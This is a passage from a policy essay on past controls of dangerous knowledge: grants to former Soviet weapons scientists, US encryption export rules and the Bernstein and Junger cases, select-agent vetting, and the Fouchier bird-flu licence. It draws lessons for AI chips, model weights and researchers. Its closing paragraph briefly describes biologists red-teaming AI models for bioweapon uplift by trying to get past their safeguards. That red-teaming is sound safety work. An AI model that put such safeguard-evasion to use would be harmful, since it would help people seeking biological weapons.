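GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined the IPP programme, whose officials claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. The auditors obtained complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these participants, 3,472 (54 per cent) claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The auditors also found that 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, which made them too young to have done much for a Soviet weapons programme.

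The 54 per cent figure is based on what participants said about themselves. Some may have kept quiet about their weapons experience, since officials at American laboratories said Russian law forbade them to ask about a participant's background. Others had a reason to exaggerate it, because weapons experience made a project easier to fund. The Energy Department had no good way of finding out the true share, which could be higher or lower.

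Managers at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists, some of whom might otherwise have moved to the West. A programme meant to reduce the danger from old weapons experts was therefore also helping weapons institutes survive. One critic told Lincoln Daily News (2011) that this probably undid whatever good the aid to the Moscow centre had done. Officials at the Livermore laboratory defended the payments to young people by saying that older colleagues could pass weapons skills on to them. That is true, but the same argument would justify paying almost anyone at such an institute for as long as it exists.

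The department also overstated how many lasting jobs it had created. It reported 350 at one Russian institute, but managers there told the auditors that only 160 people had been employed, most of them part time. These audits show poor targeting in one American programme, but not in the science centres, which required a majority of the participants in most American-funded projects to be senior weapons scientists. We also cannot tell from them whether anyone who was paid would otherwise have gone to Iran.

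### Asking scientists whether they would go

The best evidence on that question is a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. Their 2005 paper, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, reported that a fifth of the participants would consider working in a "rogue" state. According to a White House review, the survey dates from 2003 and was commissioned by the State Department office responsible for the grants.

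Ball and Gerber questioned 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes across Russia. The atomic energy ministry refused them access to its own institutes, so the sample leaves out the people who designed and built nuclear weapons there. In a lecture on the results, summarised in their *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball said half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied and failed, and 38 per cent had never applied.

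The main question was whether the scientists would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. Overall, 21 per cent said they would. The figure was 12 per cent among those with Western grants and 25 per cent among those without. (Two groups of equal size would average 18.5 per cent, so the published figures may not all be based on the same count.) Older scientists, women and those living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

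Most of the survey's respondents felt morally responsible for the uses of their research, and a majority favoured controls on weapons researchers working abroad. Sixty-one per cent said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work. A later analysis of the same people, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that younger scientists were more likely to put individual interests before social ones.

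Ball concluded that the programmes work, but the grants may not have caused the large gap between 12 and 25 per cent. Donors chose teams whose research they rated highly, and good scientists with foreign contacts have better options than working in North Korea, even without a grant. Scientists who dislike the West may never apply for its money. Grant holders also had a reason to give reassuring answers, because their patron had paid for the survey. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and region, but not for unrecorded differences in ambition or political sympathies.

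Scientists who had only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western ones. If extra income alone kept people at home, Russian money should have helped too. Either the foreign contacts that came with a Western grant mattered, or Western donors had picked a different kind of person. The failed applicants could help separate these explanations, because they too had wanted Western money, but there were only about 70 of them and Ball's figures combine them with people who never applied. When the State Department had 92 acceptable proposals and money for 31, it reasonably chose those with the most senior scientists and the best research. Drawing the winners at random and later comparing them with the rest would have given a much better answer.

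Scientists who said they would consider moving did not necessarily move. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Most of the people the West failed to reach evidently did not go to Iran. Some knowledge also left Russia without any scientist emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a growing trade in training foreign students, including a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg that the Russian government closed in 1998. Grants to weapons designers do not control what their institutes teach for a fee.

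### One scientist without a team

How much the West should have worried about each departure depends on how much one scientist could help another country's weapons program. The National Academies warned in the 1990s that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do damage even without mass emigration. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), gives reasons to think a lone expert would usually achieve much less.

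She argues that the greatest obstacle to making biological weapons is getting specialised knowledge, rather than equipment or germs. Much of this knowledge is tacit because living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably. It is also spread across a group, so a programme succeeds if its managers can get specialists to share what they learn and solve problems together. Secrecy makes this harder by keeping specialists apart.

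About fifty research and production centres took part in the Soviet programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002). The work could be so widely divided that a microbiologist from one centre might know how to grow a dangerous strain but not how to dry it, store it or load it into a bomb. A foreign government that hired her would save time on her part of the work but would still need people for the rest. If she went to a place with no competent laboratory, she might not be able to do even her own part with different equipment and colleagues.

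Individuals can still be dangerous. Fuchs gave his information to a state with thousands of scientists and engineers who could check and use it. Qian went to a poor country, but its government could build an academy around him and fill it with students. An adviser can also save an existing team from a serious mistake without doing any of the work himself. Some in the West suspected Vyacheslav Danilenko, who spent three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute, of helping Iran's nuclear programme in this way. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that he denied helping the programme and said that his Soviet work had nothing to do with weapons.

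If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, donors should have prioritised groups that had worked together and experts whom a country with a working programme might hire. The Energy Department's statistics encouraged it to pay according to the number of people supported, which counts a young technician and the leader of an experienced team as equal successes.

### When Russia no longer needed the money

By 2006 Russian officials were saying that the Moscow centre had finished its job. State funding for science had recovered, and many Soviet-era scientists had retired or died. Russian security agencies had long worried that the projects exposed the country to espionage, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. Schweitzer thinks the decisive problem was that nobody in the government would still champion the centre. Its former patron, the atomic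 energy ministry, had become a state company with more profitable business elsewhere.

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC agreement in August 2010. According to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*, the Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. The donors had no say because the scientists were in Russia and the centre needed Russian permission to operate.

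### Paying people who are already well paid

The grants were cheap because Russian science had collapsed. The Moscow centre's project spending, including equipment, averaged about $11,600 per participant in total over 18 years. An AI engineer earning $1 million a year would make that much in less than a week. Paying 10,000 such engineers their full salaries would cost $10 billion a year, more than eleven times what the centre had spent on projects by 2012.

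A government would seldom need to pay an AI engineer's whole salary, because her company already gives her a reason to stay. It would have to cover only the difference between her current pay and a rival's offer. But any engineer could seek the payment by hinting that she might leave. Russian scientists could do that too, but at $20 a day the extra expense was small.

Payment looks more practical for people who have not profited from the AI boom, such as university researchers who cannot afford enough chips. Time on a large computer might be better than cash at retaining them, much as equipment and conference travel made the Western grants attractive to Russians. Payment could also help if a laboratory closed or a government banned its work, because its staff would then be in a similar position to the Soviet scientists in 1992.

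Money would have done little to keep Qian, who already had one of the best jobs in his field. He prepared to leave when the government stopped trusting him. A foreign engineer on a high salary may value a quick decision on permanent residence more than any bonus the state could afford, and that decision costs taxpayers almost nothing.

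## Encryption research and the limits on publishing and teaching it

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only somebody with the right key can read. For most of the twentieth century, governments and armies did nearly all the serious work on it. In the United States, this was mainly the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish methods that the agency might be unable to break. Most of them had no security clearance, so the government couldn't revoke it as the Army had revoked Qian's, and their careers depended on publishing. The government therefore tried to limit what they published and whom they taught, at first mostly by persuasion and later through export licences.

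### A letter from a private address

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium that included several important papers on cryptography. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the talks might expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

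Martin Hellman of Stanford University had planned to let his students present two of the papers. Stanford's lawyer thought it unconstitutional to apply the export rules to research, but warned that only a court could settle this. *The Professor vs. the NSA* quotes him as saying that the university would defend Hellman and pay for appeals, but "we can't go to jail for you". Professors gave the students' talks so that their universities would stand behind them, and the government took no action. Hellman and his colleague Whitfield Diffie had already published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. The NSA accepted that they had done so without access to secrets, although it had regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history.

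That October George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus, applied through the university for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later the Patent Office issued a secrecy order under a 1951 law, threatening him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date and did not tell him whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

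The NSA also had some influence over research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, agreed in 1977 to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment. In 1980 Inman objected to two of them, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, saying that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. He suggested that they ask the NSA for funding instead. The NSF funded both anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to report anything that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. Rivest's employer, MIT, objected to that requirement's wording and negotiated different wording. MIT already sent the NSA its cryptography papers whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.

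### Forty-six papers

Officials had practical reasons to worry about publication. Cipher machines stay in service for decades. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, while some of its working machines dated from soon after the Second World War. A published discovery could shorten the life of the old machines or alert a foreign government to a weakness in its own codes. But American businesses had begun to depend on electronic messages, and they needed strong encryption to stop criminals and foreign agents from tampering with their data. Too much secrecy could therefore also harm national security.

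In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They recommended that authors send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for cuts or delays, explained as fully as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and could still publish if the committee sided with the agency. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and he doubted that anyone could separate basic research from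 knowledge of working systems.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found security problems in two, which the authors and the agency resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The review put little burden on authors because it ran alongside the journal's own. But it also gave the government little protection, because the researchers most likely to face an objection had the most reason not to submit their papers. The NSA worried that somebody would publish a radical breakthrough before the agency could respond.

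Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually well suited to this arrangement. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself and could tell whether a paper mattered. In most other sciences, no agency had comparable expertise.

### What counts as fundamental research

The Reagan administration was meanwhile worried about Soviet acquisition of American technology in general. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. It concluded in 1982 that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open research had contributed little of it. The panel also warned that a policy of security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken the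 country's technology, and therefore its security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production, because companies or governments ordinarily restrict the results. A federal agency that wants to keep the results of fundamental research secret must classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. The agency may not restrict how researchers carry out or report unclassified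 work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The exception is large because export controls rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called it a loophole and complained that the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive did not mention openness or urge caution in controlling unclassified information. Congress later narrowed the protection by moving all satellites, including those built for research, out of the Commerce Department's control, as COGR, an association of research universities, pointed out. Nobody has revoked NSDD-189, however, and the Defense Department has reaffirmed it in a memorandum reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

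University researchers routinely rely on a matching exclusion in the export regulations. Suppose a professor in Ohio and her doctoral student, a Chinese citizen, look for a cheaper way to train a language model and intend to publish what they find. They need no export licence to work together or to publish. They lose the exclusion if a company pays for the project and reserves the right to forbid publication. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled source code that a company lends them in confidence, so the professor may need a licence to show the student that code even if both are free to publish their own results.

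Most training methods at AI companies fall outside the exclusion because the companies keep them secret. Publishing an unclassified method generally frees it from export control, so an engineer may need a licence to explain a controlled technique to a foreign colleague but not to publish it.

### Encryption becomes a munition

Cryptographers in the 1990s could not rely on these exemptions. The State Department listed encryption software as a munition and treated showing it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anyone who wanted to export it had to pay at least $250 to register and then obtain a licence, even if they had written the program themselves and did not want to sell it.

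Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of illegal export, then dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. By then anyone with an internet connection could get PGP, so a conviction would have punished Zimmermann and frightened other programmers, but it would not have recovered the copies already distributed.

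Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department for permission before publishing it. He had described it in an academic paper, in source code and in plain English instructions, and the department told him that he would need a licence for all three. After two years of correspondence, Bernstein sued, and in June 1995 the department conceded that the paper was exempt. Snuffle was partly meant to make a political point. The rules did not control hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short fixed-length value. Bernstein thought this absurd because anyone could build an encryption system out of one, and Snuffle showed how to do it in fewer than four printed pages of code.

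In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that non-military encryption be moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. He justified controlling the software by what it could do rather than by any information it might convey. The Commerce Department then wrote stricter rules for encryption than for other software. The usual exceptions for published software and fundamental research results did not apply to encryption, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

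The Commerce rules also limited technical assistance. Americans needed a licence to give foreigners help or training intended to enable them to develop encryption products abroad that would have needed a licence if made in the United States. Teaching or discussing cryptography did not in itself prove this intention. An American could lecture on the subject in London, but she needed a licence to help a London company build a product that her employer at home could not export without one. The nuclear rule known as Part 810 works in much the same way.

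### Junger's course on computers and the law

Peter Junger taught law at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland. In May 1993 he wrote a short encryption program to show his students how computers work. He asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the NSA whether the export rules covered it, and got no answer he could safely rely on. According to his 1996 *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, written by his lawyers Gino Scarselli, Kevin O'Neill and Raymond Vasvari, he made students certify that they were American citizens or permanent residents, and admitted no other foreigners except some Canadians. When his dean requested the course materials for a colleague in China, he refused. A researcher at Oxford University posted a program that did the same thing as Junger's. Junger wanted to use it in his course, but believed he could not lawfully email a copy even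 to the researcher who had written it.

After the transfer to the Commerce Department, Junger applied for rulings on his programs and on the first chapter of his textbook. The department answered about three weeks later, in July 1997. The table combines its answers with the restrictions he had described under the earlier rules.

| What Junger wanted to do | Licence needed? | Department in charge |
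|---|---|---|
| Teach his program to citizens and permanent residents | No | State |
| Admit other foreign students to the class | Yes, by his reading, except for Canadians | State |
| Send the course materials to China | Yes, by his reading | State |
| Export the textbook chapter on paper, including its code | No | Commerce |
| Export the same chapter as a file | Yes, if it contained controlled software | Commerce |
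| Post his five programs on his website | Yes, for four of them | Commerce |

Posting an encryption program online counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. In *Junger v. Daley* (1998), Judge James Gwin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found that most internet users had almost no way to do this. He also gave the fullest defence of treating printed source code differently from code in a file. He reasoned that printed code describes how to encrypt a message, while code in a file is a working device because a user can turn it into a runnable program with a single keystroke.

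The distinction between printed and electronic code is real, but it depends on how hard the printed code is to copy. A reader abroad could type in four pages of code in an evening, or scan them and avoid most of the typing. The government recognised this and reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could easily scan. In an earlier case, the State Department had classified a floppy disk as a munition, although the disk held a verbatim copy of code printed in a book. The paper exemption protected publishers from censorship, but it also let any determined foreigner obtain the software.

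### Is source code speech?

The First Amendment to the American constitution protects speech, and courts are especially sceptical of laws that require a licence before publication. Both professors argued that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another.

The trial court in California agreed with Bernstein in 1996 and ruled against the Commerce Department's version of the rules in 1997. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the 1997 ruling two to one in May 1999. The judges accepted that code can make a computer do something, but held that it was still protected as speech, since computers would soon respond to spoken commands too. They also objected to the licensing process, which let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials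 had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not challenge the decision in court.

Gwin reached the opposite conclusion in Ohio. He conceded that code occasionally communicates ideas, but thought that nearly everyone who exports encryption software is transferring a working tool. He wrote that a recipe tells a cook what to do, whereas source code does the encrypting itself. He therefore applied a more lenient test and upheld the rules. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed him in April 2000. *Junger v. Daley*, its opinion, compares source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But the judges did not strike down the export rules. They accepted that national security can justify limits on speech if the government shows that the harm is real and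 that the limits would reduce it. They sent the case back for the trial court to examine the rules, which the government had just relaxed.

The Ohio ruling is still a precedent that source code is speech, though it leaves open how far the government may restrict code. Bernstein's larger victory did not last, because in September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear his case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. After the rules changed, the case returned to the trial judge, who dismissed it in 2003 when government lawyers gave assurances that they would not enforce the remaining rules against his research. MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* still calls the trial judge's 1997 decision the leading one on encryption and free speech, but other judges do not have to follow it.

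### Did the controls fail?

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed people to post encryption source code openly without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Companies could sell mass-market products with strong encryption in most countries after a single technical review. Exports to every country except Canada still formally required a licence, but the exceptions now covered most of what Bernstein, Junger and the software industry had wanted to do.

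Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the encryption controls failed. Knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, industry pressed for change, and the government gave up most of the restrictions. This is hard to dispute as an account of the science. The NSA never stopped the publication of the important papers of the 1970s, and by the mid-1990s a foreign programmer could learn encryption from books and download PGP for free.

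The controls did more to slow the use of strong encryption in ordinary products. A browser or email company with a legal department and millions of copies to sell cannot ignore an export rule the way an anonymous programmer can. For much of the 1990s, the government readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits (0s or 1s). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine testing a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but would need some 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. American companies therefore either made a weak version for foreigners and a strong one for Americans, or saved money by selling the weak one to everybody. When they sold only the weak version, the export rule also reduced the security of people in the United States, whose use of encryption Congress had never restricted.

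It is uncertain how long this delay lasted. Strong encryption also required a lot of computing power for the time, patents covered some of the best methods, and few customers asked for it. Most web traffic was still unencrypted ten years after the export rules were relaxed, so the rules cannot have been the only obstacle. They probably still delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years. Their benefit is even harder to measure, because the government does not publish what it learned from foreigners who used weak encryption. Careful adversaries could protect themselves with free software, so the controls would have worked best against targets who used whatever came with their computers. The controls also exposed many harmless users to thieves and foreign spies.

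### What carries over to AI methods

Bernstein's readers needed little more than a few pages of source code to encrypt messages on a home computer. A complete description of how to train a leading AI model is much less useful on its own, because training also requires a very large number of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and say that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them. A government that restricts chips can therefore slow a rival who has read every relevant paper. Officials in the 1990s had no comparable hardware to withhold, because anyone who wanted to use encryption already owned the necessary computer.

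Spreading methods can do harm even when chips are scarce. A technique that halves the computing power needed for a training run helps a rival as much as doubling its supply of chips for that run. Scher's evidence suggests that many such techniques can be developed with only a handful of chips. Once published, they are as hard to recall as PGP was.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are closer to the encryption case, as Woodward and Rogoyski argue. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, although running the model can still be expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. A company or government could run the model easily enough, but most individuals would have to rent the hardware.

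Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude from the 1990s that experts who move to better-paid jobs abroad can make controls ineffective over time. The history of encryption offers little support for this, because knowledge of cryptography spread mainly when researchers published it. Foreigners did not have to hire Bernstein or Junger to learn what they knew. The argument may well hold for AI, where some of the skill in large training runs is tacit and companies publish less, but it needs evidence from cases such as Khan's or Qian's, in which a person took the knowledge with him.

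The NSA's voluntary review of papers would be hard to repeat for AI. The agency handled 46 papers from a field of a few dozen people, while NeurIPS alone had more than 25,000 authors in 2025. Reviewers would also have to predict which small improvements will still help at large scale. Review would be more practical inside the few companies that train the largest models, which already decide what their staff may publish.

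American courts would probably treat the readable source code of a training program as speech and ask the government to show that a ban on publishing it would prevent real harm. Model weights are a harder case because both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. The closest equivalent in the 1990s was object code, the string of 0s and 1s that a computer runs directly. The Ninth Circuit panel expressly declined to decide whether object code deserved the same protection as source code.

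## Background checks for people who handle dangerous pathogens

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a microbiologist in the United States needs the government's approval before she can handle the microbes that cause anthrax or Ebola. The program covers hundreds of laboratories. By contrast, American cryptographers in the 1990s needed a licence to export some of their work, but they could begin the research without permission.

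### Three vials of plague

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a company that sold microbes only to established laboratories. No law prevented him from owning the bacteria, but to pass as a laboratory he faxed the company a false letterhead with his home address. He then called to complain about slow delivery, which made the staff suspicious, and police found the unopened vials in his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

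This history comes from *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* by Morse (2015), who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helped design the rules. In 1996, Congress ordered the health department to list the most dangerous microbes and toxins, which became known as select agents. From April 1997, laboratories that sent or received them had to register with the CDC, but a laboratory that only kept anthrax in its freezer did not.

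In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete. Congress passed two laws in response. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain categories of people from possessing select agents, and a 2002 law on bioterrorism required laboratories to register the agents they held and submit the name of everyone who needed access to them.

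The list had 65 entries when Morse wrote, including some that threaten only crops or livestock. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the agents that could do the most damage if misused. They chose 13, now called Tier 1 agents, including anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered and more than 13,000 people had approval.

### What the FBI checks

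Suppose a university hires a microbiologist to work on anthrax. The university must be registered or apply for registration, and it adds her name to the registration. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, she gets an identifying number from the Justice Department, fills in a form and gives two sets of fingerprints, which the university sends to the FBI. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases and report whether she is a "restricted person". The CDC or the agriculture department then decides whether to grant her access.

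The 2001 law excludes anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- uses illegal drugs;
- is in the country unlawfully;
- is a citizen of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless she is a permanent resident;
- has a formal ruling of mental incapacity against her, or a past committal to a mental institution;
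- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

Officials can also refuse a person whom police or intelligence agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

Most of these criteria are matters of record, so analysts can apply them consistently to thousands of people without the interviews with neighbours that agents conducted for nuclear scientists. But the checks reveal little about a person's character, so they clear a thief with a clean record and exclude a capable scientist with one old conviction.

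The procedure is also awkward for foreign recruits. According to the FBI's instructions, a foreigner who applies from abroad has no record of legal entry, so the check will wrongly flag her as an illegal immigrant. The university therefore has to bring her to the United States before it knows whether she will be allowed to do the job.

For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable before she starts, and keep assessing her afterwards. The CDC lets each institution design its own programme. Staff attend annual briefings on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour by colleagues. These measures can reveal problems that no database contains, but a scientist who fears losing her access may hide an illness or avoid treatment for it.

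### Bruce Ivins

The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court weighed the evidence. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in his care, but the National Research Council, which reviewed the science in 2011, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The council did not examine the rest of the investigation or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

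If the FBI was right, the attacker was a specialist whom the Army had trusted with anthrax for years. The new records check did not remove him, and he still worked at the laboratory in 2008. Morse reports that the spores' apparent origin in a federal laboratory strongly influenced the later Tier 1 rules.

Continuing assessment might have caught such a person, but it would also flag many innocent people. If one of the 13,000 approved people were planning an attack, and the assessments wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a hundred, they would flag about 130 innocent people and at most one attacker. A laboratory that suspends everyone it doubts will lose many good scientists, but waiting for firm evidence may mean acting too late.

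Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010. They reported 88 losses, but investigators confirmed only one, a shipment that the FBI believed a courier had destroyed by accident. This record is mildly reassuring, but microbes multiply, so someone could take a small sample and grow more without any vial going missing. Thefts were probably rare before the rules too, and nobody knows how many people the checks deterred. Morse concedes that a trained person can also find many of the listed microbes in nature, so the controls are most useful for those that are hard to get elsewhere, such as smallpox.

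### Fewer papers for the money

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the main attempt to measure the harm to science from these laws. The study counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, left out reviews and other work that the rules did not affect, and compared the totals with research funding. It did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not on the list. Morse gives the figures below, except for the last column, which is calculated from them.

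| Subject of the papers | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If Morse's figures are right, papers on *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, also became about 50 per cent more expensive. Relative to that, the cost of an anthrax paper rose 3.7 times and that of an Ebola paper only 1.5 times. Discover's *Study*, which quotes Scientific American, instead says that the figures for *Klebsiella* stayed the same. If so, the laws could account for more of the increase for anthrax and Ebola.

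Even the large increase for anthrax may have had other causes. Funding rose sharply after the attacks, and a new grant takes years to produce papers, so the ratio of papers to funding would have fallen for a while under any rules. Morse adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising price of laboratory animals and of experiments in high-security laboratories. The same laws covered both microbes, yet productivity fell much more in anthrax research. Ebola laboratories may already have had such strict precautions that the new rules changed less, or anthrax may have received more of the new money. The study cannot separate these explanations, so its estimate of a two- to fivefold increase in cost is best read as an upper limit on the rules' effect.

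Some of the harms that scientists predicted did not occur. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that there was no mass departure from the field and that a few favoured institutions did not come to control it. The number of papers rose, and new authors entered the field, though many did not stay. Joint papers with foreign scientists became more common in Ebola research but declined in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. The access rules would be a surprising cause of that decline, because they applied least to that work.

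Some scientists nevertheless described long delays. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that she had waited about a month for access to the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, newcomers needed six to nine months to enter even a less secure laboratory for training. The Army required psychological and medical tests beyond the FBI's check, so civilian laboratories may have been quicker. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection.

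Most of the complaints were about paperwork, security equipment and having to record tiny volumes of liquid. In a survey that Morse cites, 93 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI's check as the most effective part of the rules. It may therefore be possible to make the programme much cheaper while still vetting individuals.

### A licence to publish bird flu research

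The American programme restricts who can handle dangerous microbes, but approved scientists are still free to describe their results. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, lost that freedom for several months. In September 2011 he told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human influenza. An American advisory board asked him and a second team to leave some details out of their papers, then changed its mind.

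Fouchier had followed the safety rules of the Netherlands and of the American agency that funded him. But those rules covered the laboratory work, and Dutch officials wanted to assess how dangerous the manuscript was. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the government saw an export licence as the only tool available. The journal *Science* is American, so sending it the paper counted as an export under European rules on dual-use goods.

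Those rules, like the American ones, exempt fundamental research. Fouchier claimed the exemption, but he had also described his work as a step towards preventing bird flu or developing vaccines, which sounds more like applied research. If he published without a licence, he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He said in April 2012 that he would never apply, then did so under protest. Henk Bleker, the responsible minister, told the lower house of parliament that the government had not banned publication (Tweede Kamer, 2012). Bleker granted the licence that month, and the paper appeared in June.

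Erasmus went to court to have the requirement overturned. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, citing the need to prevent the spread of weapons. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 because Erasmus had already received its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The appeal court did not decide whether the work was fundamental research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assume they still need a licence. To get a ruling on these questions, a researcher would have to go to court before applying, or after a refusal, and delay publication while the court considered the case.

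The licence did little to contain the knowledge, since Fouchier had announced the main result in Malta and the paper eventually came out in full. It did give officials time to consider the risks. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences later proposed a permanent, independent commission that could advise scientists from the start of a project, when plans are easier to change, but the government decided in 2014 that its own offices had enough expertise.

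### Testing AI models for biological risk

AI companies hire biologists to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The biologists try to get dangerous answers out of the model and record how easily its safeguards fail. Many of the best experts are Canadian, British or from the European Union, and the deemed-export rule can apply when a colleague in California shows them the results. The exemptions for published information and fundamental research seldom apply, because the companies keep the results confidential.

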